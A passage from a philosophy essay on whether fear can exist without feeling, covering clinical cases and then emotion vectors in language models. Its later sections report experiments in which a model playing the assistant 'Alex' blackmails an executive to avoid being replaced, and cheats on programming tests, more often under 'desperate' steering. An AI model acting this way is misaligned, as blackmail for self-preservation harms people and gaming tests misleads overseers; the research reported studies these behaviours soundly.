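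Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues examined six patients in 1988. They accepted only people who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes the tests. The examiners used heat, pinpricks and heavy pressure, squeezed the patients' calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients barely flinched. They did not complain or get angry, and some laughed.

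Berthier's group also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, the patients first called a shock painful at 5.1 milliamperes, against 3.9 for five healthy people. The researchers did not consider this difference significant, although Griffith and Kind point out that it is more than 25 per cent. The gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was over 600 per cent greater in the patients. They seemed to notice pain at roughly the usual point but not to mind it. One of Stengel's patients likewise said of a prick, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

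Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, adds that painful stimuli still made the patients' hearts beat faster and their skin sweat, whereas Twin Matt doesn't sweat. The patients also lacked his motivation to avoid harm. Some put their fingers into flames or jabbed objects into their own eyelids. Another recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not get out of its way, and five of Berthier's six patients ignored spoken warnings. Twin Matt, by contrast, wants to get away from the tiger and does what he can to escape. Asymbolia therefore bears on whether someone can have the feeling and none of the motivation, but it doesn't test the claim that two people with the same beliefs and desires can differ in fear.

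### What asymbolic patients have lost

The answer depends on what has gone wrong in these patients, and philosophers disagree about that. Nikola Grahek thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a component that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act, and that asymbolic patients have only the sensation. Bain borrows a comparison between these patients and a security system that detects an intruder but sounds no alarm.

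Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that Grahek has mischaracterised the condition, and that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. He thinks a pain is a kind of command from the body to protect some part of it, for example by keeping weight off an ankle. On his view, the patients still receive the command but no longer take it seriously. Griffith and Kind report that he compares them to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise that the policeman is talking to him.

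Bain thinks each account explains only half of the patients' behaviour. If only their pains were abnormal, the patients should still step out of the way of a lorry. People born unable to feel pain try to avoid injury, so a lack of pain or unpleasantness doesn't explain a general indifference to danger. But if the patients' pains were as unpleasant as anyone's, as Klein's account seems to imply, it would be strange that they neither wince nor pull away, and that they say that nothing unpleasant is happening. The review of Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a different problem, that his account still did not explain why the pain isn't unpleasant.

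Bain therefore combines the two ideas. He holds that an unpleasant pain represents damage to one's body and represents that damage as bad. Someone who has stopped caring about his body cannot experience damage to it as bad, so his pain loses both its unpleasantness and its power to motivate. His lack of care also explains why he ignores threats that involve no pain. Frédérique de Vignemont has offered cases that she thinks separate pain from bodily care. Klein replies in *Pain, care, and the body* (2017) that those cases are weak once we properly understand how pain and bodily care are related.

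Whether Klein or Bain is right matters to the extended twin argument. If Klein is right, the patient's pain is much the same as before and his attitude to it has changed, which is roughly what Scarantino asks us to suppose about Twin Matt and the feeling of danger. If Bain is right, the pain feels different once the motivation goes. A twin who lost all the urgency of fear might then lose the dread as well, in which case Scarantino could not assume that the twins share the feeling. Bain's account explains more of what the patients say, particularly their denial that anything is unpleasant, but it relies on taking their words, the weakest part of the evidence, at face value.

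### Whether the patients are in pain at all

Griffith and Kind argue that the clinical reports do not show that asymbolic patients feel pain. Many of the patients also had aphasia, a disorder of language, and may not have understood the questions. When Schilder and Stengel pricked their first patient's hand and asked whether it had hurt, she said that it did, but that she didn't know what it was, and she touched her chest. In 1931 two patients recalled that the examiners had inflicted pain but said they themselves had not felt it. In 1948 Rubins and Friedman described two more who repeatedly denied that a pin hurt, even when it drew blood.

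In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) agree that the condition is rare and the reports are ambiguous, but they note that some patients without aphasia do describe pain, and that people whose pain has changed so much would be expected to struggle for words. Patients who never call anything painful may be insensitive to pain, in which case doctors should not have classed them with the others. They add that one well-documented patient would show that the sensation can occur without the aversion. They also point to similar but more common conditions. Patients on morphine often say for a while that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and people who feel detached from themselves sometimes say similar things.

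Their point about rare cases is sound, but it needs a thoroughly documented patient, and the best candidates are not ideal. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that Berthier's group tested their six patients soon after a stroke, that the damage often spread well beyond the insula, and that nobody has replicated the finding. It describes a patient who lost most of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides and could still find pain distressing. So the sensation of pain may sometimes occur without its usual unpleasantness, but damage to the regions researchers have blamed does not reliably remove that unpleasantness.

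Even a perfect case of pain that doesn't bother the person feeling it would not settle the question for fear. We can describe a pain's location and quality without saying whether it bothers anyone, but dread is hard to describe apart from the urge to escape.

### Fear without the amygdala

The case of S.M., a woman who lost her amygdala on both sides of the brain to a rare genetic disease, provides evidence about fear itself. Justin Feinstein, Ralph Adolphs, Antonio Damasio and Daniel Tranel described her in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011). They took her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house, showed her frightening films, gave her questionnaires and had her record her emotions over three months. She had always said that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but in the shop she held one for more than three minutes, touched its tongue and kept asking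 to handle more dangerous snakes. In the haunted house she led the way and startled an actor by poking him. She never reported more than minimal fear, though she felt other emotions, including excitement and disgust at films that would normally provoke them.

S.M. understands that snakes can bite and knives can kill. She once walked home calmly after a man held a knife to her throat, and she went back to the same park the next day. Her case therefore supports the old objection to the view that emotions are judgements, since she can judge that something is dangerous without fearing it. But like the asymbolic patients, she also seems to lack the desire to keep away from danger, as we would expect if that desire is closely connected to the feeling of fear.

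The feeling of fear and its outward signs also returned together. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and identical twin women with the same kind of damage take one breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which is harmless but makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three women panicked, but only three of twelve healthy volunteers did. S.M. gasped, waved towards the mask and called for help, and she was surprised by how the fear felt. In 2016 Sahib Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues gave the twins a drug that makes the heart race. Both became anxious, and one had a full panic attack.

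So the amygdala is not necessary for feeling fear. It plausibly connects what people see and hear with fear, while signals from inside the body can cause fear by another route. In Scarantino's terms, S.M. would still have a system that produces urgent tendencies to escape, but the sight of a snake would not activate it. She would then be a real example of the break between recognising danger and getting the urge to flee that Scarantino has to allow in Twin Matt. Twin Matt's break would have to be much more selective, because he still strongly wants to avoid being eaten.

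### Autonomic failure and spinal cord injury

If fear is the feeling of bodily changes, as William James claimed, it should weaken in people whose bodies change less or who feel the changes less. James could only ask his readers to imagine subtracting these bodily feelings from an emotion, but something like that has actually happened to these people.

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, but patients can still move and think normally. Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan reported in 2001 that these patients described slightly weaker emotional feelings than healthy people. In 2004, the same three researchers, with Heims and other colleagues, found that patients performed normally on tests of recognising emotions and making risky choices. They should have done worse if those abilities depended on feedback from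 the heart and skin. The two findings are compatible if this feedback contributes to how an emotion feels but has little influence on what the emotion does. They are hard to reconcile with the view that an emotion consists entirely of such feedback.

After a spinal cord injury, the body can still react in some ways, but many of its signals no longer reach the brain. George Hohmann, a psychologist with such an injury, interviewed 25 injured men in 1966. They reported less fear and anger than before, and those with higher injuries, who had lost more sensation, reported the greatest change. One man explained that he still shouted and swore at injustice, because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but that his anger had lost its heat. If we take his description literally, he is very close to an unemotional twin for anger. He believes that someone has done wrong, wants to stop it, and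 acts angrily for a reason he can state.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the decline. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher reported in 1988 that people with spinal injuries had strong emotions, and that many felt some of them more intensely than before their injuries. Bermond and colleagues found no general loss of emotion in 1991. Hohmann had relied on men's memories of how they used to feel. Serious injuries also change people's lives in ways that could strengthen or weaken their emotions. A follower of James can reply that these people still have feeling in their faces, and that some nerves from the heart and gut bypass the spinal cord. The evidence weakens the case for a strict version of his theory but doesn't rule out a smaller role for the body.

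It creates a more specific difficulty for Deonna and Teroni. A man who is paralysed below the neck can be terrified, even though his legs are not getting ready to run and he could not feel it if they were. They would have to say either that he feels his body as ready when it isn't, or that the readiness he feels is mostly his brain preparing movements that no longer follow. The second answer is reasonable, and it suits Scarantino, who never required a tendency to reach the muscles.

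### Faces that people do not see

The reverse twin has the urge without the feeling. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger published the best-known experiments on emotion without feeling in 2005. Participants had to say whether a face on a screen was male or female. Just before each face, the experimenters flashed a happy, neutral or angry one, too briefly for anyone to notice. Participants then poured themselves a fruit drink and drank as much as they liked, or took a sip and said how much they would pay for it. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and were willing to pay more for the drink. But the type of face made no difference to how they rated their feelings.

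Winkielman and Berridge concluded that the faces had caused an unconscious emotional reaction. However, a general rating of one's mood might miss a weak, brief feeling. A 2012 follow-up by Bornemann, Winkielman and van der Meer gives some support to the original interpretation. They recorded tiny movements of the frowning muscles while people looked at facial expressions shown very briefly. The muscles responded differently to angry and happy faces, but telling people to attend to their bodies and feelings did not help them identify the expressions. Whatever reaction they had was at least hard for them to notice. The drinking result still needs to be replicated in a large study, because it depended on whether people were thirsty, and psychologists have failed to replicate many other effects of stimuli that people don't notice.

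Even if the effect is real, the participants were not much like the reverse twin. They drank a little more or a little less, but nothing interrupted them, held their attention or kept them from doing something else. The experiments may show that a positive or negative state can affect what people do without their feeling it, which would count against theorists who say that every affective state is conscious. But they don't show that people can have an urge with control precedence without feeling it. Scarantino needs this stronger claim if he wants evidence, and not only a definition, to support unfelt fear in human beings.

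### Why none of them matches Twin Matt

Of all these people, the fearless bomb-disposal operator comes closest to the soldier at the circus. Lesions that abolish fear or stop pain from bothering patients also seem to remove much of their interest in avoiding harm, while the operator keeps that interest and acts on it. But his calm usually comes with skill and confidence, and if he is more confident than a frightened colleague, the two do not share all their beliefs. Real cases tend to involve several differences at once, whereas Scarantino imagines only one. His opponents can therefore explain each real case by some further difference, although this does not show that Twin Matt is impossible.

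It is fairly easy to find people whose heart rate and sweating change without any reported feeling, or who report the feeling without those changes. It is much harder to find someone who plainly feels dread but has no inclination to escape. Courageous operators felt afraid and carried on, but they may have had an urge to escape and not acted on it. S.M. had neither the dread nor the inclination to escape in the pet shop, and had both under the mask. Asymbolia is the only candidate for a case of the feeling without the inclination, but the patients deny that the feeling is unpleasant, so it may no longer be the feeling that the argument requires.

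Researchers in these studies recorded pulses, hormones, ratings and performance, but they did not directly measure control precedence, the degree to which a goal takes over someone's memory and attention. A better test would compare parachute trainees who give the same estimates of the danger and of their own ability but differ in how frightened they are. Such pairs probably exist, since confidence does not predict fear perfectly. The trainees could try to recall a route they had just learned, or keep still when the drill required it. If the more frightened trainees did worse, fear would have an effect that their stated beliefs do not explain. If they did just as well, it would be harder to argue that Regular Matt's confusion is typical of fear rather than of people who have never practised being in danger.

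## Artificial systems that represent emotions internally

In people, beliefs, feelings, bodily changes and urges tend to change together, so it is hard to change one without changing the others. This is easier in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, because researchers can find patterns of internal activity associated with desperation or calm and strengthen or weaken them without changing the situation. This raises a new version of the problem of the two Matts, because a system could have a state that resembles a person's representation of fear and still not be afraid.

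### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied these activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns also prominent in neutral dialogues. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, whose activity they could measure in any other text.

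The vectors respond to what a text means. In one test, a user says she feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. She expresses no fear, but the "terrified" vector is more active if she has taken 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than if she has taken 1,000.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding them to the model's activations or subtracting them as it runs. In one scenario, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Without steering, Alex blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount of "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. The researchers used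 an early version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

They found a similar effect in programming tasks with no honest solution. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when strongly steered against desperation, and about 70 per cent of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. Steering also changed the model's stated preferences among activities.

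Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it shows patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts help produce these patterns. They don't claim that it feels anything.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found that they organise emotion concepts in a similar way. The main difference between the vectors matched how pleasant people consider the emotions, with correlations of up to 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The match for arousal was weaker, at 0.45 or less compared with 0.66 for Claude, and it depended on which model had written the stories. The study didn't use the vectors to steer the models, so it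 doesn't show that the vectors affect what these models do.

### A topic, a character and a working state

A psychology textbook represents fear as a topic, and a novelist represents a character's fear when she keeps track of how frightened her hero is. Regular Matt, by contrast, is in a state that works the way fear does. Language models clearly do what the textbook and the novelist do. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) locates the processing of emotional content in the middle layers of several models as they infer what someone feels. It is harder to tell whether language models are ever in a state like Regular Matt's.

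Researchers' descriptions can obscure the difference between representing an emotion and having one. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports steering emotion in several languages and describes this as shifting "the model's internal affective state". But the steering may change only which emotion the model represents, just as a novelist can make a scene sadder without becoming sad.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, the character the model plays when it talks to users, but did not find any. The same vectors represent the emotions of the Assistant, the user and people in stories. The model represents the current speaker's emotion differently from the other speaker's, but it still did so when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". This suggests that the model represents the Assistant's desperation the same way it represents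 anyone else's.

Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist writing about the Assistant. The comparison fails in one important respect. Unlike a threatening email sent by a desperate man in a novel, one that the model writes as the Assistant can reach a real recipient if the model has access to an email account. The Assistant's represented desperation therefore helps to determine what a real system does. The researchers reasonably conclude that calling the vectors "just" character simulation would be a mistake.

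It doesn't follow that the vectors work as emotions do. A program could contain exactly the same "desperate" vector but use it only to move desperate customers' letters to the top of a pile. The program and Claude would be component duplicates with respect to that vector, yet nobody would call the program desperate. The steering results show that Claude differs from this program, because its vectors influence its choices. But Twin Matt's belief that the tiger is dangerous also influences his choices, so a state must influence choices in a particular way to be an emotion.

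The blackmail experiment produced a pair somewhat like the two Matts. With the "desperate" vector added, Alex considered its options with growing urgency and decided that threatening Kyle was its only chance to survive. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, but Alex then argued calmly that blackmail was ethically justified. The same explanation would fit both runs if it mentioned only that Alex aimed to avoid replacement and believed a threat would work.

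However, the wording of Alex's reasoning is poor evidence of what caused it. In the programming tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often without visible signs of emotion in the text. A model can also write frantic sentences just because the character it is playing would. So we need to look at how the internal state affects the rest of the system.

### Checking for control precedence

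Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply to the Anthropic study in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They argue that emotions interpret situations and, in response, reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. In their view, Claude's vectors partly do the first but not the second, so they fall short of functional emotions. Frijda's notion of control precedence, the way an emotional tendency takes over from other activity, allows a more detailed comparison between the vectors and emotions.

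**Interruption.** As Claude failed one programming test after another, the "desperate" vector became more active, and the model eventually abandoned the honest solution for a trick. It changed its method but was still trying to pass the tests. Alex's turn from reading email to threatening Kyle looks more like an interruption, although Alex got the new goal from the emails. A clearer test would give an agent an unrelated job, such as translating a long report, and introduce a threat halfway through. If steering towards fear made the agent drop the translation more often, even when the threat could wait, the fear vector would be interrupting its work.

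**Hold on attention.** Goldenberg and Gross argue that fear does not narrow attention in a language model, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. But a fixed structure can still attend to different things, as a brain can without being rewired. Language models have a mechanism, also called attention, that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one, and these attention weights change with the text. Neither Goldenberg and Gross nor Sofroniew and colleagues measured whether an active "afraid" vector makes a model attend more to the threat and less to everything else. Researchers could test this by hiding a useful but unrelated fact in the text and checking whether a model steered towards fear overlooks it.

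Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe did much better than chance on dialogues like those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

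There is some evidence that traces of emotion can last longer. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) could still detect the emotion of a user's message well into the reply in two small models, with anger and fear lasting longer than joy and surprise. But the emotion was the user's, and a listener can remember that someone was angry without being angry. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) produced persistence by attaching a separate emotional state to a model and making it slow to change. When that state was most resistant to change, the agent never recovered during the conversation, even after a reconciliation. Designers can therefore add persistence, but this result doesn't show that language models already have it.

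Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for, because a language model can reconstruct an emotion from earlier text when needed. This is a good reason not to require continuous activity. But Frijda argued that an emotional tendency survives interruption, and a tendency that disappears and keeps coming back would meet that criterion. The relevant test is to interrupt the agent with a pleasant, unrelated question and see whether it returns to the threat without a reminder. In the programming transcript, the "desperate" vector rose over several failures and fell when the trick worked, as we would expect of an emotion, but each failure could also have triggered it anew.

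The best evidence that emotion narrows the use of information comes from anger. A little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but a larger amount made it less common, apparently because it disrupted Alex's planning. Alex announced the affair to the whole company and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Regular Matt also has useful information and fails to use it.

Strong steering might disrupt planning whatever the vector represents, so the experiment needs a comparison with equally strong steering along unrelated directions. The programming results are also mixed. In one run with added desperation, the model wrote a function that checked only ten numbers in a list and assumed the rest followed the same pattern. That was hasty, but the model could only cheat this way because it had examined the tests closely and noticed that their numbers were regularly spaced.

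**Preparation for action.** Just before Claude begins a reply, its emotion vectors predict the emotional content of what it will write. Across eight prompts, the correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.59 when the researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message. The model seems to be preparing a tone for its next few sentences, whereas fear prepares a person by making some actions easier and others harder. Nobody has shown that an active emotion vector makes it hard for a model to do what it judges best.

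That last possibility is worth testing because it corresponds to Regular Matt's inability to stand still at the closed door. Suppose the emails say that Kyle's wife already knows about the affair, and that the company will keep Alex if Alex does nothing. Researchers could ask Alex how likely a threat is to work, and compare only steered and unsteered runs in which it gives the same estimate. If Alex still threatened Kyle when steered towards desperation, something other than its stated expectations would be causing the threat. However, the estimates Alex writes down might not be the ones that guide its behaviour.

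Goldenberg and Gross's other objection is weaker. They note that brain activity varies widely between instances of the same human emotion, and take the consistency of Claude's vectors as a sign that the vectors represent concepts. But averaging over 1,200 stories yields a single vector for each emotion however much the stories differ, so the vectors' consistency doesn't show that the individual instances are alike. Most motivational theories also predict variation, according to Scarantino, because people pursue the same emotional goal by different means in different circumstances.

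### Vaidya's calm, angry machine

If some emotions are judgements, a machine could have them even if it failed all these checks. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, defends this view for anger in machines with no organic parts. He opposes the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because emotions require feelings and machines cannot feel.

Vaidya rejects the first premise by appealing to how people regulate their emotions. Suppose a woman is angry with a colleague who harmed her. Years of practice in meditation and breathing let her get rid of the tension in her body and nearly all the angry feeling. She still judges that he wronged her, and may act on that judgement later. Vaidya concludes that she is still angry, so neither the feeling nor the bodily changes are essential to anger. He thinks a machine with general intelligence could make the same judgement and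 be angry too. But he thinks rage and compassion do require feeling.

An opponent might say that the woman's anger becomes a new kind each time the feeling or her pulse changes. Vaidya answers that every drop in heart rate would then create a separate kind of anger, even a drop she couldn't notice. This is a good answer, but the twin argument leads to a different objection. The woman may have completely forgiven her colleague and still judge that he wronged her, in which case the judgement is not enough for anger.

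Vaidya's argument also leaves out motivation. He considers feeling, bodily change and judgement, and infers that judgement is the essential one because an emotion can occur without the other two. But if the woman is still inclined to get back at her colleague whenever she sees him, a motivational theorist can say that this inclination is what makes her angry. If she isn't, it is doubtful that she is angry at all. Vaidya has a good case that a machine could be angry without feeling anything, but a weaker case that judgement alone would be enough.

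His view also has the awkward consequence that someone who trembles on a bridge she judges to be safe has only a fear-like feeling. Most people would say that she is afraid.

Vaidya reports that the philosophers Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that ChatGPT already has what it needs for emotions if emotions are clusters of beliefs. The case of the two Matts is a direct objection to the idea that emotions are clusters of beliefs. Whether ChatGPT has beliefs is a separate dispute.

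### Machines without feelings or bodies

Motivational theorists can accept unfelt emotions in machines, as they do in animals. Goldenberg and Gross agree that an emotion needs neither a feeling nor a biological body. They compare a possible machine emotion to the fear of a threatened group, whose members together focus on the threat and decide faster. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) also treats emotions as processes that bias what a system retrieves, how it evaluates options and what it does. It asks whether such processes could exist without consciousness.

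Theorists who identify emotions with feelings will say that such a machine has at most something that accompanies emotion in people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that current language models may have the computational structure of emotions but, as far as anyone can tell, not the experience. If so, a model could be like the reverse twin, who has the urge to escape but feels nothing.

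*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) doubts that a machine could perform the function of feelings without having them. It holds that feeling is the most basic form of consciousness, and that a full explanation of what feelings do would automatically explain why they are felt. Steering experiments can't settle whether such a machine would have feelings, because both sides of the debate can expect the same behaviour. Chalmers's argument from replacing neurons one at a time doesn't settle it either, since no language model has a human's functional organisation.

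The lack of a body is another obstacle to attributing emotions to artificial systems. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out that these systems lack organic bodies and evolved nervous systems as well as feelings, and says they have "emotion-related competencies" rather than emotions. A theorist who thinks emotions depend on the body might accept a substitute, such as a robot's battery and motors, if the system monitored and depended on them.

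During a long programming session, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active when the Assistant noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its limited budget and still had work to do. A budget that can run out is faintly like a body that gets tired. But on William James's view, fear is the feeling of changes in one's own body. To feel fear, the system would also have to sense changes in itself as it reacted to the danger, and nothing in the transcript suggests that it did.

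These disagreements are about emotion, which is a separate matter from moral status. If Scarantino is right that fear need not be felt, finding fear in a machine would not show that it can suffer. A machine might also have experiences without having any state that functions as an emotion.

### Whether training gives a state a function

Scarantino's own definition also requires an emotion to have a function that depends on its past effects, which no check on present behaviour could establish. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* asks what purpose Claude's equivalents of emotions could serve when Claude doesn't need to survive as we do. It suggests that they are more than a trivial by-product of learning which words go together.

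Unlike Swamp Matt, whom lightning created with no past, a trained model has a history. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the model's connections to reduce its errors. This process doesn't require models to compete as animals do in natural selection, but Scarantino's definition doesn't seem to require competition either. If a representation is there because it helped the model succeed in training, it has a function in much the same sense that a learned habit does.

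It is harder to tell which function a model's representation of desperation has. In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in texts that people wrote. It probably learns to represent desperation because desperate people speak and act differently from calm ones. The function of that representation would then be to predict text. Suppose a character in a story is terrified of a harmless kitten. Real fear would be a mistake because she is in no danger, but a representation of terror succeeds if it helps the model predict that she will scream.

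Later training, in which developers reward the model for behaving well as the Assistant, for instance by completing tasks, could give the "desperate" vector another function. If the vector had helped the Assistant get out of difficulties, and training had strengthened its influence for that reason, it would exist partly because of what it did for the Assistant. This would resemble the history that Scarantino requires, although getting out of a difficulty in a programming task is very different from escaping a predator.

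The evidence doesn't show that this has happened. Sofroniew and colleagues found that later training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active. The pattern was almost the same for neutral and distressing questions, though somewhat stronger for distressing ones. That looks more like a general change of manner than the development of a system for dealing with trouble. To find such a system, researchers would have to compare versions of a model from different points in training and show that an emotion vector came to control actions because those actions had succeeded.

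Frijda's definition of emotion can be applied without this evidence. It depends on how a tendency takes control, not on where the tendency came from, so a machine could meet it regardless of what its training rewarded.
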